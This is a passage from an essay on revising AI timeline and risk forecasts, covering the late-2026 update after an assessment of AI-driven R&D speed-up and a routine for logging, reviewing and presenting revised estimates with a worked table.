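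In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the forecast much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI itself. Under even their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

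They were right to take such a surprise seriously, but the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain number. A true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not have surprised METR, and the lower end would justify a much smaller revision. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge it.

### A review routine

A forecaster should log each estimate with its outcome, period, condition and date, along with the version of any measure it relies on. Grace and colleagues restated the 2022 survey's 50% date from 2059 to 2060 after improving their code and data cleaning. The one-year difference hardly matters, but readers who find both dates need to know that the respondents' forecasts didn't change.

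The log should also separate the reasons for each revision. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for automated coding in April, it listed a new version of METR's measure (a change of measure), results from new models (new evidence), and a faster estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, which is largely a change of judgement. If a revision comes mostly from judgement, the forecaster should be slower to rebuild a plan around it.

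Quarterly reviews seem frequent enough for horizons of a few years, with an extra review after a large surprise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). No model had passed 24 hours, but with ten months left it was clear that one probably would. Reviews that change little are also worth publishing, so that readers don't see only the dramatic revisions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, is an example.

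A forecaster should add a later end date when the old one no longer leaves enough time to act. If a new law takes four years to pass and enforce, an estimate that runs through the end of 2030 stops being useful for planning that law at the start of 2027. The forecaster should still keep the old date until it expires, since dropping it early would let her avoid being scored on it. A conditional estimate needs to be revised when its condition is met. Once AGI arrives, an estimate for "within ten years of AGI" has a fixed end date, and the time left before that date starts to shrink.

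A revised forecast should show the old and new figures side by side, along with how much the old figure would have changed through the passage of time alone. For example, the forecaster who said 10% in 2021 might say 7% at the start of 2027 and add an estimate for the end of 2036.

| Date of estimate | Period ends | Estimate | Old estimate adjusted for time alone | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
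| 1 January 2021 | End of 2030 | 10% | | 1.0% |
| 1 January 2027 | End of 2030 | 7% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| 1 January 2027 | End of 2036 | 17% | | 1.8% |

She now thinks each year is over 70% more dangerous than she thought in 2021. A headline that gave only the first two estimates would suggest that the risk had fallen from 10% to 7%. Comparing the 10% with the 17% would correctly show an increase, and the comparison would be fair because both estimates cover ten years.
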